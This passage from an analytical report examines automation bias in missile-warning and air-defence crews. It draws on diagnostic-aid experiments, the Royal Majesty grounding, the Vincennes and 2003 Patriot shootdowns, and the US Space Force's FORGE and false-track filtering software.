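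Students in the manual group, who had the same training but saw no diagnosis on the screen, could nearly always work out the fault from the readings. This is strong evidence that the readings were good enough.

The first experiment also complicates the case for status displays. The three aided groups had different amounts of help:

| What the aid did | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
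| Gave a diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
| Gave a diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Gave a diagnosis and carried out the repair once the student agreed | 5 of 14 |

With such small groups, these differences are not meaningful. The students who received only a diagnosis did no better than those who were also told what to do, whereas in the icing experiment the pilots who received only a diagnosis did better. The students may have done no better because all three groups had to reject the same diagnosis to avoid the error. A warning officer would also have to reject the machine's diagnosis, so removing only the advice about how to respond from the officer's screen may give little protection.

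Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. When two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, they opened 97.6% of the necessary readings. For the most complex faults, they also had to adjust the system and see how it responded, and they completed 91.1% of the necessary checks. Students whose aid carried out repairs for them were the most likely to skip those adjustments, although they usually opened the readings. Similarly, on a warning watch, telephoning a radar site takes more effort than looking at a second screen, so a hurried officer is more likely to skip the call.

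### Looking without taking it in

Most of Bahner's students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked it incompletely, but about a fifth had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. In the first of the two later experiments, 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had done so.

These numbers imply that at most 69% of complete checks caught the error. Twenty-four aided students caught it. If all of them had opened every necessary reading, there would have been 35 complete checks in total, 24 of them successful. The true rate would be lower if some of these students caught the error from only part of the evidence.

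The logs show that while the aid was working correctly, the students who would catch its error and those who would miss it spent about the same time on each reading. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, those who caught it slowed down, apparently because they had noticed that something did not fit. The others kept to their usual pace.

When a check of this kind fails, the student may have understood the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, or may have looked at the number without taking it in. In the second experiment, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch stopped the simulation for each of 88 students as soon as the student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had seen.

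Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when it was much lower. Only one student knew about all the contradictory evidence and still accepted the diagnosis, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

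Five people are too few to establish how common each explanation is. Someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may also reconstruct a memory to match it, so the students' answers do not prove that they failed to notice the low flow when they looked. The results still fit the timing data from the first experiment, and together they make inattention a better explanation than a deliberate decision to trust the machine.

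At a warning post, a log showing that an officer opened the satellite display does not prove that the officer checked the warning. A commander could ask the officer to describe what the display shows before reading out the machine's assessment. The officer would then at least have to interpret the display, though the Berlin group did not test this arrangement.

### After the aid has failed once

Half of the 88 students had already seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. Only 2 of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. The early failure also made them check more, from 92.0% of the necessary readings to 97.4%. (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch measured checking only in the half of the sample that had the longer sessions.)

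The students' trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure, then recovered slowly as it gave correct diagnoses. Their checking did not slip back in the same way. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can regain trust in a system without returning to careless habits. But the longer sessions contained only two hours of work, and nobody had to keep checking for months.

A long run of correct diagnoses mattered less than the researchers expected. Among students with no experience of failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The difference was not significant, and it ran counter to the usual view that complacency builds up over time. An officer might therefore defer to new software in the first week.

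Experience with one kind of failure does not seem to make people suspicious of a system in general. Bahner and colleagues let half of their students experience two missed alarms during training and told the others only that failures could occur. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18% of the students who had experienced missed alarms overlooked it, compared with 80% of the others. At the second missed fault, the groups were almost equal, at 18% and 22%, because everyone had by then seen the aid miss one.

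Missed alarms in training did not change how thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses or how many followed the wrong one. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often when the aid was silent.

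These findings qualify the 2010 review's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Instructions alone clearly failed, since every student had heard the warning. Direct experience of a wrong diagnosis greatly reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The same effect may have helped the American crews resolve the second false alarm of June 1980 so quickly. But if the effect is as specific as it was in Berlin, a crew that has learned to question false attack messages may be no better at noticing that the system has failed to report a real launch.

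All the participants were students, and in every session the aid failed within a few hours. The experiments show that people can have adequate evidence and fail to use it, but the percentages can't be used to estimate how often missile-warning crews would do so.

### The Royal Majesty's matching positions

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995. About an hour into the voyage, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position and its heading and speed since then. This method does not detect sideways drift caused by wind and current. More than 30 hours later, the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course.

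In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, the National Transportation Safety Board (1997) found that the officers had plenty of evidence that could have exposed the error. Small abbreviations on the GPS display showed that it had lost its satellite signal. The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which worked out the ship's position from radio stations on land and did not depend on the GPS antenna, but the officers did not regularly compare the two positions.

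The ship's crew checked their progress by plotting the ship's position on a chart every hour. However, they took those positions from the faulty GPS receiver, so each one seemed to confirm that the ship was on course.

The ship's autopilot had a safeguard with the same weakness. It compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and was supposed to sound an alarm if they differed too much. Once the GPS receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both estimates relied on the same compass and speed sensor. The two estimates drifted from the ship's true position together, so the alarm did not sound.

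The Loran-C position was independent evidence, like the direct displays that bypassed NORAD's computers in 1980, but the hourly plots were not. A warning officer who compares a fused assessment with a map drawn by the same software also gets no independent check, and the agreement between the two can make the officer more confident in a mistake.

The officers also misread evidence from outside the ship. One mistook a buoy on the radar for the one he expected, which was many miles away. Another did not see the next expected buoy but told the captain that he had. Either observation could have revealed the error if the officers had not already believed the GPS position. The expectation that kept them from comparing the two receivers also influenced how they interpreted what they saw.

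### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

The officers of the Royal Majesty believed incorrect equipment readings, whereas the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misreported the crucial fact, which their equipment showed correctly.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988 when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles that destroyed the aircraft and killed all 290 people on board.

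Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The US Navy's 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system, which showed that the airliner had been climbing throughout. Fogarty's team concluded that the crew had access to the correct altitude, and attributed the false reports to stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected.

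The display made this mistake easier. It gave the altitude as a number on a small screen and did not directly show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. An operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next, in the middle of a gun battle. The captain relied on what others called out, so one person's misreading could mislead the whole team. One later explanation is that the system had reassigned the airliner's original track number to another aircraft, which was descending, and that somebody looked up the old number. If so, that person may have read the altitude correctly, but for the wrong aircraft.

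The Vincennes case suggests that officers may not make better decisions when they see less-processed data. Infrared intensities and radar echoes leave far more room for interpretation than an altitude in feet, so an officer who already expects an attack could read one into them. A computed indication that the aircraft was climbing would have been more processed than the altitude on the screen, and probably more useful to the captain.

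None of the Berlin experiments took the readings away completely, so they do not show that officers would be better off with the conclusion alone. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis did so by using the readings, and an officer who receives only a fused assessment cannot make that kind of check.

An officer with independent data can therefore catch an error, but the chance of doing so depends on how the officer uses the data and how obvious the disagreement is. The comparison rule that Strategic Air Command adopted after June 1980 addressed the risk that an officer might not look at the data. The disagreement in that incident was stark, and an officer would be less likely to notice that the satellite had reported two launches and the fused assessment three, or that a radar had detected a missile a few minutes too early. Such discrepancies are more like the low nitrogen flow that three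 students looked at and remembered as normal.

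## Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war

The best-documented military case of people supervising automated classification comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft with the Patriot air-defence system. A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a van in which two operators watch the tracks that the software has built and classified. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

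US units fired in 11 engagements, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two were against friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged that eight of the nine missile interceptions had succeeded and that the ninth probably had. In a third friendly-fire incident, which Bertuccelli (2004) lists, a Patriot radar illuminated a US F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the radar, but nobody was hurt.

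Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, and the Board thought Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even with only one million observations, two shootdowns would be an error rate of 0.0002%. But enemy missiles were so rare that the share of engagements against friendly aircraft was

2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

By the same arithmetic, most attack warnings are false. The software was also wrong more often than the number of shootdowns suggests, because crews did not fire at every false track. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes the reporter Riggs, who was in a command post when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

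### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, which seemed to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's two airmen.

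The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. Hawley's 2007 report says they had less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably more reliable, since the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. In a minute, the crew might have been able to ask another unit what it could see. But FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had engaged a real ballistic missile the day before.

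After this shootdown, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system could fire. The units left the automatic mode on, so standby was all that prevented a launch.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and radar interference had created a false track. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from the battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot under pressure. The first launcher to become ready engaged the track automatically. Patriot's newest interceptor has its own seeker, which searches for the target as the interceptor gets close. The seeker found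 a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The official summary differs from Hawley's account on whether the radar track came from the aircraft or from interference, which affects what a more skilled operator could have noticed. As The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports, US Central Command found that operators at two batteries and the command post had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that the command post had ordered the launch of two interceptors. Hawley, who had read documents from the inquiries, explains how the launch happened, which the summary does not.

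Central Command also found that the second battery's report made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. That report was weak confirmation because both batteries used the same kind of radar and were prone to the same classification errors.

### What the crews could see

According to Breaking Defense (2018), most Patriot screens of the time showed the flight paths of aircraft and missiles tangled together in shades of green or grey. The operators also had information about how each object was moving. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and found that identifying a track depended partly on interpreting its movement correctly. The missile-warning equivalent of what these operators saw is a single-sensor report with some measurements attached.

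Radar engineers call this kind of display synthetic video. Raw video shows the echoes more or less as they arrive, so an operator can sometimes see a faint target that the computer has missed, or doubt a false target that it has accepted. The computer can also recognise a target that the operator would dismiss. The published summaries of the two shootdowns do not mention anyone looking at raw video.

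Hawley, who had some experience with Patriot's predecessor, Hawk, as an air-defence officer in the early 1970s, considers Patriot's semi-automatic mode only slightly more automated than Hawk and its automatic mode the big change. This suggests that Patriot crews lost control of the firing decision when they switched to automatic mode. But Hawley compares how much of the engagement the computers handled and does not describe what Hawk's screens showed, so the comparison does not establish that Hawk crews saw raw returns or would have avoided these mistakes.

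Raw returns would probably not have saved the Tornado, because it was a real object flying towards the battery and its echoes would have shown that. The useful evidence was how it moved over time. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Raw returns might have helped more with the F/A-18 if Hawley is right about the interference, since an operator who knew what interference looked like might have doubted the track. But the operator would have had to find and interpret the right echoes in the short time available.

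### How the Army came to trust the system

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the laboratory's study of the crews' part in the shootdowns and traced the causes back decades. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected in a nuclear war would have been hostile, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley took part in early studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable against conventional aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode.

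This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi Scud missiles flew too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came away confident in the system. In Hawley's account, Patriot's culture came to emphasise reacting quickly, firing early and "trusting the system without question."

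Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training and procedures did not cover it. This omission was serious because a crew that has never heard of a particular error has little reason to look for it. The Berlin students at least knew that their aid could give a wrong diagnosis.

The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that drilled crews in routines at the expense of judgment. Crews could master the routines and believe they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery vans and battalion command posts. Hawley concluded that this training and staffing had made crews prone to automation bias.

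Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared how long it took to qualify for similar jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller at a regional centre | 28 to 40 months |

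The Israeli figure includes time in more junior posts, and Hawley and colleagues did not claim that either of the longer programmes was the right length. Still, an American officer could be running engagements after about a quarter of the Israeli preparation. The American crews' weakness therefore looks more like a skill they never developed than one they lost. Hawley and colleagues also cite the psychologist Gary Klein's argument that software that filters information can keep newcomers from ever becoming experts, because they never see the patterns experts rely on. This may well have happened to Patriot crews, but nobody measured whether it did.

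Hawley's explanation is persuasive, partly because it came before the events. An unpublished early version of *The Human Side of Automation*, which Hawley wrote in 1992, warned about these problems. A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told Hawley that the draft had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". But after eleven years of giving this warning, Hawley may also have been quick to see it confirmed. Two shootdowns cannot show how much each cause contributed, and there was no comparison group of crews with longer training or less trust in the software. Hawley acknowledges that human factors specialists are good at predicting what kinds of errors will occur, but very weak at predicting how many or when.

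### Who could have stopped the second engagement

Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight. The Army's board found that there was enough evidence after the launch on 2 April to end the engagement, and recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not ending it. Hawley called this "an obvious example of hindsight bias". The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and Hawley doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

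Central Command eventually took no disciplinary action over the F/A-18. It had earlier found no negligence in the Tornado case, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). These decisions do not establish whether the evidence on the screens was good enough.

The board and Hawley could both be right, because a display can contain enough evidence to expose an error that most people with that crew's training would miss. Hawley's objection is a strong defence of the tactical director, but it does not show that the evidence was missing. The board's reports were classified, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the evidence was. Researchers could test this by replaying the engagement to crews who do not know how it ended and counting how many abort it. If experienced crews usually did so and newly qualified ones did not, the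 fault would lie mainly in training and postings. If hardly anyone did, the board's finding would look like hindsight.

Investigators of a more recent shootdown blamed both an individual and the organisation. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US F/A-18s and hit one. The ship's data link, which shares tracks between units, had been down for about three hours that evening. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the investigators cited a false belief that the link and the IFF were working. Task & Purpose reports that they found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

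### Faults that skill could not repair

The Tornado's IFF problem did not depend on the skill of the Patriot crew. The British inquiry concluded that the IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The airmen had checked their switches and had no reason to use the procedures for flying without IFF. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

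All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted mode that might have provided a backup, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. This may have made the codes harder to get, and it left the crew with a narrower view of the air traffic around them.

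The classification rules were also too broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the inquiry thought they should have concentrated on those Iraq was known to have. As a result, an ordinary descent towards an airfield could match the profile of an attacking missile. The people who planned the Tornado's return route had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

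The Defense Science Board found that some of these problems affected far more than one battery. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".

A more skilled crew might still have helped at the last step by waiting or questioning the symbol. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, and these operators could not have known that their classification rules were too broad or that a friendly aircraft's IFF had failed.

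### Advice and changes

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF system, sharing information better between air-defence systems, and giving operators more oversight and control of engagements. It also suggested more protection for friendly aircraft, such as safe return corridors. In passages that Hawley quotes, it asked for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Board still regarded Patriot's missile defence in Iraq as a substantial success, and accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system.

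The first big change came during the war, after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this more or less took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask first. The units did not fire again, and luckily there were no more missiles to shoot at.

*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a later modification, called Weapon Safe, that dealt more directly with what had gone wrong on 2 April. This setting requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, so crews no longer need to keep launchers on standby to prevent unintended firing. The Army also tested a larger battalion control team, modelled on the combat information centres of Aegis cruisers. The crew of the Vincennes worked in such a centre when they shot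 down an Iranian airliner in 1988, so extra people and screens don't guarantee that a crew will identify its target correctly.

Training changed less. By 2017 instructors were using incidents like those of 2003 and teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but courses were not substantially longer. When the Army tested new Patriot software a few years after the war, friendly-fire errors and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". The Pentagon's director of operational testing later said Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

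Most of the soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed ranked automation bias low among eight possible problems, because their training had stressed a lesson from 2003, the consequences of simply accepting the system's firing recommendations. They considered an incomplete understanding of how the system works the most damaging problem. The most technically experienced soldiers worried more about automation bias than the others did, possibly because they were better at recognising it. The rankings measure opinion, so they do not show that the bias has gone away.

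### Firing and reporting

A missile-warning officer reports an attack but does not fire at it. On 2 April 2003, the Patriot launch required no further human decision after the order to ready the launchers. A false strategic warning normally has to get past other command posts and senior commanders, some of whom may have independent evidence, before it can lead to a nuclear strike. A warning officer also usually has several minutes to decide, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one.

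But a report can also set off automatic consequences. In June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference to end the false alarm, and a command aircraft took off as a result. The tactical director in Iraq made a similar mistake with a routine order. Both understood the words of the order but not everything other people or machines would do in response.

Patriot crews also had to pick out a few enemy missiles among thousands of friendly flights, using mainly one kind of radar. Warning officers rarely face so much other traffic, and they can compare infrared data with radar data. They can also revise a report as new data arrive, whereas a Patriot crew that fires too early can change its mind only while the interceptor is in flight.

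## What missile-warning officers see today

The United States keeps partly secret how much of the infrared and radar data its warning officers can still compare. The public evidence comes mainly from a redacted 2011 instruction, interviews with satellite crews and announcements about new equipment. According to these sources, software prepares the tracks and measurements that crews use, but a person still judges whether each track is a missile.

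### The 2011 instruction

US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, issued Strategic Instruction 534-16 in September 2011 to govern missile warning. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018. Hayes (2026) summarises the 111-page document in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, but warns that newer rules may have replaced it and that much of the equipment may have changed. The basic arrangement seems to have lasted at least another decade, because a directive from Space Operations Command (2022), then the part of the US Space Force that ran the warning units, still placed their sensor work inside the same warning system.

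The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch or nuclear explosion against a background that includes the aurora, glare from the Sun and interference. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens the United States or its interests, and notification means telling the command centres. If noise or a satellite looks enough like a launch, "the sensor system and or operator" could release a report. This phrase comes from a general definition. Read literally, it allows for software sending a report that no person has examined, but it is weak evidence that this happened, because an operator releases each report in the more detailed procedures that Hayes quotes.

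The Mission Control Station at Buckley, a base in Colorado, combined data from the infrared satellites into event reports and sent them to NORAD, Strategic Command and other users. It seems to have used only infrared data, since the warning radars had their own sites. A team at NORAD then correlated the event with other information and made a recommendation to NORAD's commander, who assessed whether North America was under attack. Officers at Buckley therefore worked fairly close to the data from one kind of sensor. Officers at NORAD could compare infrared with radar, but only after other people and computers had processed both.

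The communications software also removed a comparison similar to one that had helped in June 1980, when different posts noticed they were receiving different versions of the same message. By 2011 the system was sending each report over two routes, a fast one for normal use and a slower one that was more likely to survive an attack. Once the fast copy arrived, the software discarded the slow one as a duplicate. This sensibly avoided showing officers a duplicate that could look like a second missile, but it also meant they could not notice when the two copies disagreed. It is unclear whether the software kept the second copy if it differed from the first.

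### Speed in the theatre, certainty at home

The instruction set different standards for two kinds of warning. Strategic warning, which covers an attack on North America, had to be "unambiguous". Theatre warning covers shorter-range missiles fired at forces in a war zone, and these may land within minutes. To get reports as fast as possible, theatre commanders had adopted a policy called "assured" warning, under which they accepted more false reports that would send soldiers to bunkers unnecessarily.

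Most of the detailed procedures that Hayes quotes come from the theatre rules, so they may not apply to nuclear warning. In peacetime, a theatre operator had to take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. The site commander could reduce this to one action in a crisis or war. The two-action rule was meant to prevent accidental releases. It did not require a second person or further evidence, so dropping it would not remove a check on whether the missile was real.

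The Missile Warning Center, in NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex, made the check. Its staff joined a conference call with the theatre users, compared the report with all their other information, and decided whether it was real or false. They did this while the users were hearing the first report, so they could correct a false warning but not prevent one.

The instruction also defined two kinds of error:

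- A false report was one that an operator released although the event did not meet the release criteria or did not happen.
- A mission failure was an event that met the criteria but that no operator released.

Under these rules, an operator who held back a doubtful track that turned out to be real had caused a "mission failure", whereas one who released a false one could send a cancellation. Operators therefore had good reason to release when in doubt. This makes sense for theatre warning, but the Mission Control Station also handled strategic warning. Most of the missiles its crews saw in later years were theatre missiles, so they may have got most of their practice under rules that favoured speed. Whether this affects their judgment of a strategic warning is an open question.

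Hayes objects to the strategic standard for a different reason, and thinks it is misleading, "if not delusional", to design procedures around unambiguous reports when real information is usually degraded. The objection has some force, because a demand for unambiguous reports could discourage a sensor crew from passing on doubts that would help the officers who receive its report.

### At the satellite crews' consoles

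The main American warning satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Those in geosynchronous orbit, which keep pace with the Earth's rotation, each carry a scanning sensor that sweeps the Earth and a more accurate one that stares at a chosen area. Crews at Buckley decide where to point the staring sensors. In C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021), the squadron commander, Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Davenport, said that the satellites passively collect infrared light and "then our mission team interprets those IR collects."

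The interview was about the night of 7 January 2020, when Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. The missiles were in the air for about six minutes. The crew identified the missiles' class and where they were heading, and telephoned a warning to two command centres, all in half the time the rules allowed. The Space Force keeps the exact limit secret.

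Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* gives more detail about Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. A sound alerts the operators that something looks like a missile. They check its trajectory and developing profile, and a second experienced operator has to agree. One sergeant described a crew with two junior members who processed data and called out what they saw, two crew chiefs who confirmed it, and another person who moved between the chiefs to make sure everyone understood the situation the same way. Ayre's *Seconds Matter* (2026) likewise describes a watch on which tracks start to fill the screens after the first alert.

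These crews seem to work with something between raw data and a single-sensor report. Software finds the object and builds a track before the alert sounds, but the operators can still examine how the track develops and reject it. It is unclear from the published accounts whether they can also open the heat intensities behind a track. Davenport's remark suggests that they see something fairly close to the sensor data, but "IR collects" could mean anything from an image to a list of measurements. The second operator helps guard against a misreading, but if both operators are looking at the same track, an error in how the software built it can mislead them both.

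The crews get far more practice with real launches than most of the people in the monitoring experiments got with real faults. Davenport put the 2020 total at about 1,000 missiles, and Hayes cites a more recent figure of six to twenty on a quiet shift. The crews also replay old events and run training scenarios. They sometimes get feedback. After the January 2020 attack, they watched the news coverage and later learned what had happened on the ground.

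But most of this practice comes from wars fought by others. It should help an operator recognise a rocket motor, whoever fired it. It gives much less experience of a large attack on North America, or of a computer fault that looks like one.

About 25 people work on the floor at Buckley, most of them enlisted. The staff who look after the computers and links behind the warning network have also become more junior, according to U.S. Space Force's *Cheyenne Mountain Systems Center*. Lieutenants now usually command these crews, which used to have more senior officers on the floor. A warning officer who sees a blank display may depend on these people to find out whether the link has failed. Rank is a poor guide to their ability, and a colleague described them as intimately familiar with the system. Still, a crew commander a few years into a career is unlikely to have worked with older equipment.

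### Filtering out false tracks

The clearest official example of machine learning in American missile warning is a project to reduce false tracks. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that the project won an internal Space Force competition and received a $5.4 million budget. The software uses dozens of features of each track, such as its speed, altitude and motion, to classify it as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real events.

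According to Sodders, Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and get about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Together these figures imply about five real events a month, but Davenport's count for 2020 works out at more than eighty missiles a month, so the figures are probably counts of different things. If the software performed as well on a live watch as in the trial, crews would still see 240 false tracks for every real one, down from 1,200.

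The trial's perfect record on real events is less reassuring than it sounds. Sodders does not give the number of real tracks. If the mix was the same as in normal operations, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 real ones. When a test finds no misses among n real tracks, the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 83 this is about 3.5%. Software that missed one real launch in a hundred would have about a 43% chance of passing a trial with 83 real tracks. The developers may well have used many more, which would make the result stronger, but real tracks from past operations cannot include a weapon that nobody has launched yet.

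The crew's skills depend even more on whether operators still see the tracks that the software rejects. Sodders writes that the software will reduce the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that operators will never see most of them. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which is developing the software, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would mark a track as probably not a missile, then show it to the operator, who would decide.

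If Stengel is right, operators still see false tracks and can disagree with the software, as with the colonoscopy aid that draws a box on the video. If the software removes the tracks, operators lose most of their examples of what a false launch looks like and could be less able to recognise one that the software misses. Both descriptions could be true, for example if the software hides the obvious cases and marks the doubtful ones.

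Anita McCorvey, who led the winning team, said the aim was to reduce what operators have to read and evaluate "so that all they have to do is make the final decision". This is a reasonable way to help an overloaded crew, but if taken far enough, it would also create the situation Bainbridge described, in which people make the final decision without doing the work that would prepare them for it.

The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by March 2025, but it does not seem to have announced that it did.

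### The new ground system

The Space Force is replacing the SBIRS ground system, which processes the satellite data, with one called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Sodders explains in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that FORGE will process data centrally from old and new satellites, including large groups in lower orbits. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, said the old system alone could not handle that much data. The extra satellites should help crews follow hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre and are harder to track than ordinary ballistic missiles.

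Parts of FORGE are already in use. According to Space Operations Command, the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted new processing software on 23 September 2025, after accepting the hardware in April 2024. The command describes the software as faster, more accurate and "more automated". Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, quotes the squadron's director of operations as saying the software lets operators send better warning messages.

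The 11th Squadron mainly supports theatre commanders and intelligence work. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron carries out the round-the-clock strategic watch, and Sodders says FORGE will support it from early 2027. Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) reports that officials expect the command-and-control part to be fully working in 2028. Groller told Breaking Defense that FORGE will not completely replace the older system for strategic warning until then. The programme has had delays before. Government auditors warned in 2023 that key parts might not be ready until after 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2025).

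The Space Force retired its last two Defense Support Program satellites, a series that dated from 1970, in September 2026. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the service was still preparing to field the next generation. Another part of the new system is at an earlier stage. *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the contractor Kratos completed a review of the requirements for its work on the medium-orbit warning programme in November 2026.

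| Change | Status in late 2026 | Likely effect on the crew |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE processing for the 11th Squadron | In use since September 2025 | Faster and more automated processing of infrared data |
| FORGE for the 2nd Squadron's strategic watch | Planned for early 2027 | The same, for the crews who would report a nuclear attack |
| Full replacement of the SBIRS ground system | Expected in 2028 | One central system for old and new satellites |
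| Matching satellite data with ground radar in FORGE | Planned, with no public date | Infrared and radar reports could arrive already combined |
| Machine learning to reduce false tracks | Due in early 2025, with no public confirmation | Operators see fewer false tracks, or see them marked as doubtful |

Of the planned changes, matching satellite data with ground radar could bring crews closest to a fused assessment. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, a senior officer on the programme, said that FORGE could correlate a SBIRS detection with information from ground radar. This should improve tracking, but it would also put one system between the crew and both kinds of sensor. It is unclear from public descriptions of FORGE whether crews will still see the separate satellite and radar reports behind each match.

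Medeiros also said that with older technology "you had to sort through it to get to the truth". That sorting slows warnings, but it may also be how operators learn what the sensors produce when there is no missile.

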